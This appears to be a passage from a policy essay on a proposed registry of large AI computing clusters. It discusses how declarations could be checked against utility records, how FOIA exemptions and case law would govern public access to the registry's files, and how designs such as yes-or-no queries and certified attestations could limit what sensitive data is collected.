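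The simplest remedy is to have each operator list its utility, account numbers and meter numbers on the declaration form, and have each tenant name its landlord. Utilities would report the account and meter numbers of their large customers. A large account that no operator had listed could point to an undeclared cluster, though many such accounts would belong to steel mills or chemical plants.

### What could the public demand to see?

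A registry would receive FOIA requests for its files from reporters, residents and probably rival companies. To withhold them, it would rely most on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The leading case on what "confidential" means is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

The *Argus Leader* wanted the name and address of every store in the program and the yearly amount each store received from it. The Agriculture Department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. Under a test that courts had used since 1974, the government usually had to show that disclosure would cause "substantial" competitive harm. A trial judge found the evidence of harm too speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade group took over the case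 and won in the Supreme Court.

The Court rejected the 1974 test because the law's text doesn't mention competitive harm, and it gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Because the Court left open whether the government must also promise secrecy, the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider both whether the owner keeps the information private and whether the government gave an assurance of secrecy. That assurance can be implied, for instance by a long history of protecting similar records. But if an agency tells companies in advance that it will publish the information, it loses its protection as soon as they submit it.

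The division between store addresses and store revenues would suit a compute registry well. The registry could state on its form that it will publish each operator's name and the site's county, and promise to withhold contracted capacity, metered peaks and construction schedules. The promise would protect a company less if it had already announced its campus's size, since the Court doubted that information could be confidential if its owner "shares it freely". For other companies, the registry would not need evidence about each site to show that they keep this information private. In the food-stamp case, such evidence came from three retail chains and an officer of a trade association.

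Later decisions have narrowed the exemption. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied a 2016 amendment under which an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Exemption 4 protects a company's commercial or financial interests. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm* explains that competitive harm therefore matters again, though it need not be substantial. A registry could easily describe the harm from releasing an operator's plans for the next three years, but would find it harder to do so for a peak recorded five years ago at a well-known campus.

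A 2025 decision could cause more trouble. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organization, had asked the Labor Department for reports on the makeup of federal contractors' workforces, and the department withheld 16,755 of them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ordered their release because they were not "commercial." To qualify, Judge Johnstone wrote in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), information must be made for sale or describe an exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. One contractor, a security company, objected that its number of guards showed how many hours of guarding it could sell. The court found the connection too indirect because sales also depended on schedules, wages and other facts missing from the reports. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the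 department did not seek a rehearing, and its deadline to seek Supreme Court review passed.

A requester could make the same argument about IT load, because the megawatts of computing equipment at a site suggest how much computing a company could sell, much as the number of guards suggests how much guarding it could sell. Contracted capacity and metered demand are safer from disclosure because they describe a purchase of electricity. The operator's own declaration of IT load might therefore have weaker protection than the utility's record of the same site. Johnstone also listed inventories, customers' identities and the terms of a deal among the information that courts do protect, and a count of AI chips is plausibly an inventory.

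*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, a law review essay, argues that *Argus Leader* made it easier for companies to hide damaging information about environmental harms, health risks and failures of oversight. People who live near a large data center campus might reasonably want to know whether the registry is doing its job. A registry could partly address this concern by publishing how many mismatches it found and how it resolved them.

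Congress could settle most of this through Exemption 3, which covers records that another law specifically protects. The Agriculture Department also invoked Exemption 3 in the food-stamp case, but an appeals court held that the law the department cited did not cover the amounts the stores received. A registry statute should therefore name the figures it protects, and because it would be a new law, it would also have to cite Exemption 3.

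### Why a combined file is more sensitive

A registry's complete national file could be more dangerous than any single record in it. One utility's file might show that a campus draws 310 megawatts, and a county permit might list its backup generators. The registry's file would rank every large AI cluster by size and list its owner, the substation that feeds it, how long it could run on its own power and when it will expand. A saboteur could use the file to find the sites where an attack would do the most damage for the least effort. A competitor could add up a rival's sites to estimate its total computing power, and a foreign government could estimate the whole country's.

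Courts and presidents have accepted similar arguments. In a 1989 case about criminal records, the Supreme Court held that a compiled file can threaten privacy even if each entry is public somewhere, because finding all the entries would otherwise take so much work. The 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that harms national security. In Utah, Rocky Mountain Power made a similar argument for commercial information when it sealed details that someone could combine to work out a price.

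Keeping all the records in one place also increases the risk of theft. In 2015, the US government discovered that intruders had copied its background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Stealing those files from thousands of separate employers would have been harder.

The argument has limits because news reports, permits and satellite images already reveal where many large data centers are and roughly how big they are. The registry would mostly add ownership, exact figures, backup power and future plans. Those details deserve the strongest protection, and addresses need much less. The argument about combination may not help under Exemption 4 either, since the Ninth Circuit held that collecting indirect information over several years did not make it any more commercial. A specific statute would be a better basis for withholding records that could help saboteurs.

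### Designs that reveal less

The registry can reduce these risks by collecting less. The least revealing option is to ask the utility a yes-or-no question. Suppose the operator of the invented campus reports 300 megawatts of IT load, a PUE of 1.25 and 65 megawatts of turbines. The campus should then draw about 310 megawatts from the grid at its peak. Allowing a 5 percent margin, the registry asks whether the campus ever drew more than 326 megawatts, and the utility answers no.

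A yes-or-no answer tells the registry almost nothing new, so there is little to steal. But a "yes" would not show whether the campus had reached 330 megawatts or 600, and officials would respond very differently to each. The registry would also have to limit the number of questions. If a site's peak could be anywhere between 0 and 512 megawatts, nine yes-or-no questions that each halve the range would find it to within 1 megawatt. Even one answer reveals something about a customer's electricity use, so the utility would still need legal permission to give it.

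A signed attestation gives the registry a little more to rely on. The operator would declare its contracted capacity and metered peak, and an officer of the utility would certify that both matched the utility's records, with penalties for a knowingly false statement. The registry would hold two exact figures but no bills or contracts, so it could not look for things the utility had not been asked about, such as a second account or a sudden drop in demand when new turbines started. It would also depend on a utility that might earn more than $100 million a year from the operator. Auditing a random sample of attestations would help. The registry should send the utility only those two figures, since the utility doesn't need to know the operator's IT load or chip count.

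Officials could also read the records at the utility's office without taking copies. FOIA generally covers only records that an agency has created or obtained, and in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) the Supreme Court held that a private organization's data did not become agency records just because the government had a right to get them. A requester therefore could not get the contract through FOIA, but might get the inspector's notes. This approach would produce weaker evidence and take longer. An official who found a discrepancy would need a copy to prove it in court, and by then the utility's customer might have learned of the visit. The registry also could not easily recheck last year's figures if a new suspicion arose.

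The remaining option is to collect full records but let only a small, security-cleared staff read them, and to log every search. This gives up the least information and allows hourly comparisons, searches across several sites and preparation for a trial. But the combined file still exists, so one theft or one corrupt employee could expose all of it. A small staff would also take longer to review each site, and fewer people could notice its mistakes.

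A registry could reasonably use attestations for every declared site and call for full records only when an attestation failed or the site came up for a random audit. Most honest operators would then never have their bills or contracts in a federal file. Attestations cannot find an undeclared cluster, because they start from a declaration. To find one, the registry would still need each utility's list of customers above the threshold, but the list could give only names, addresses and account numbers, without megawatt figures.
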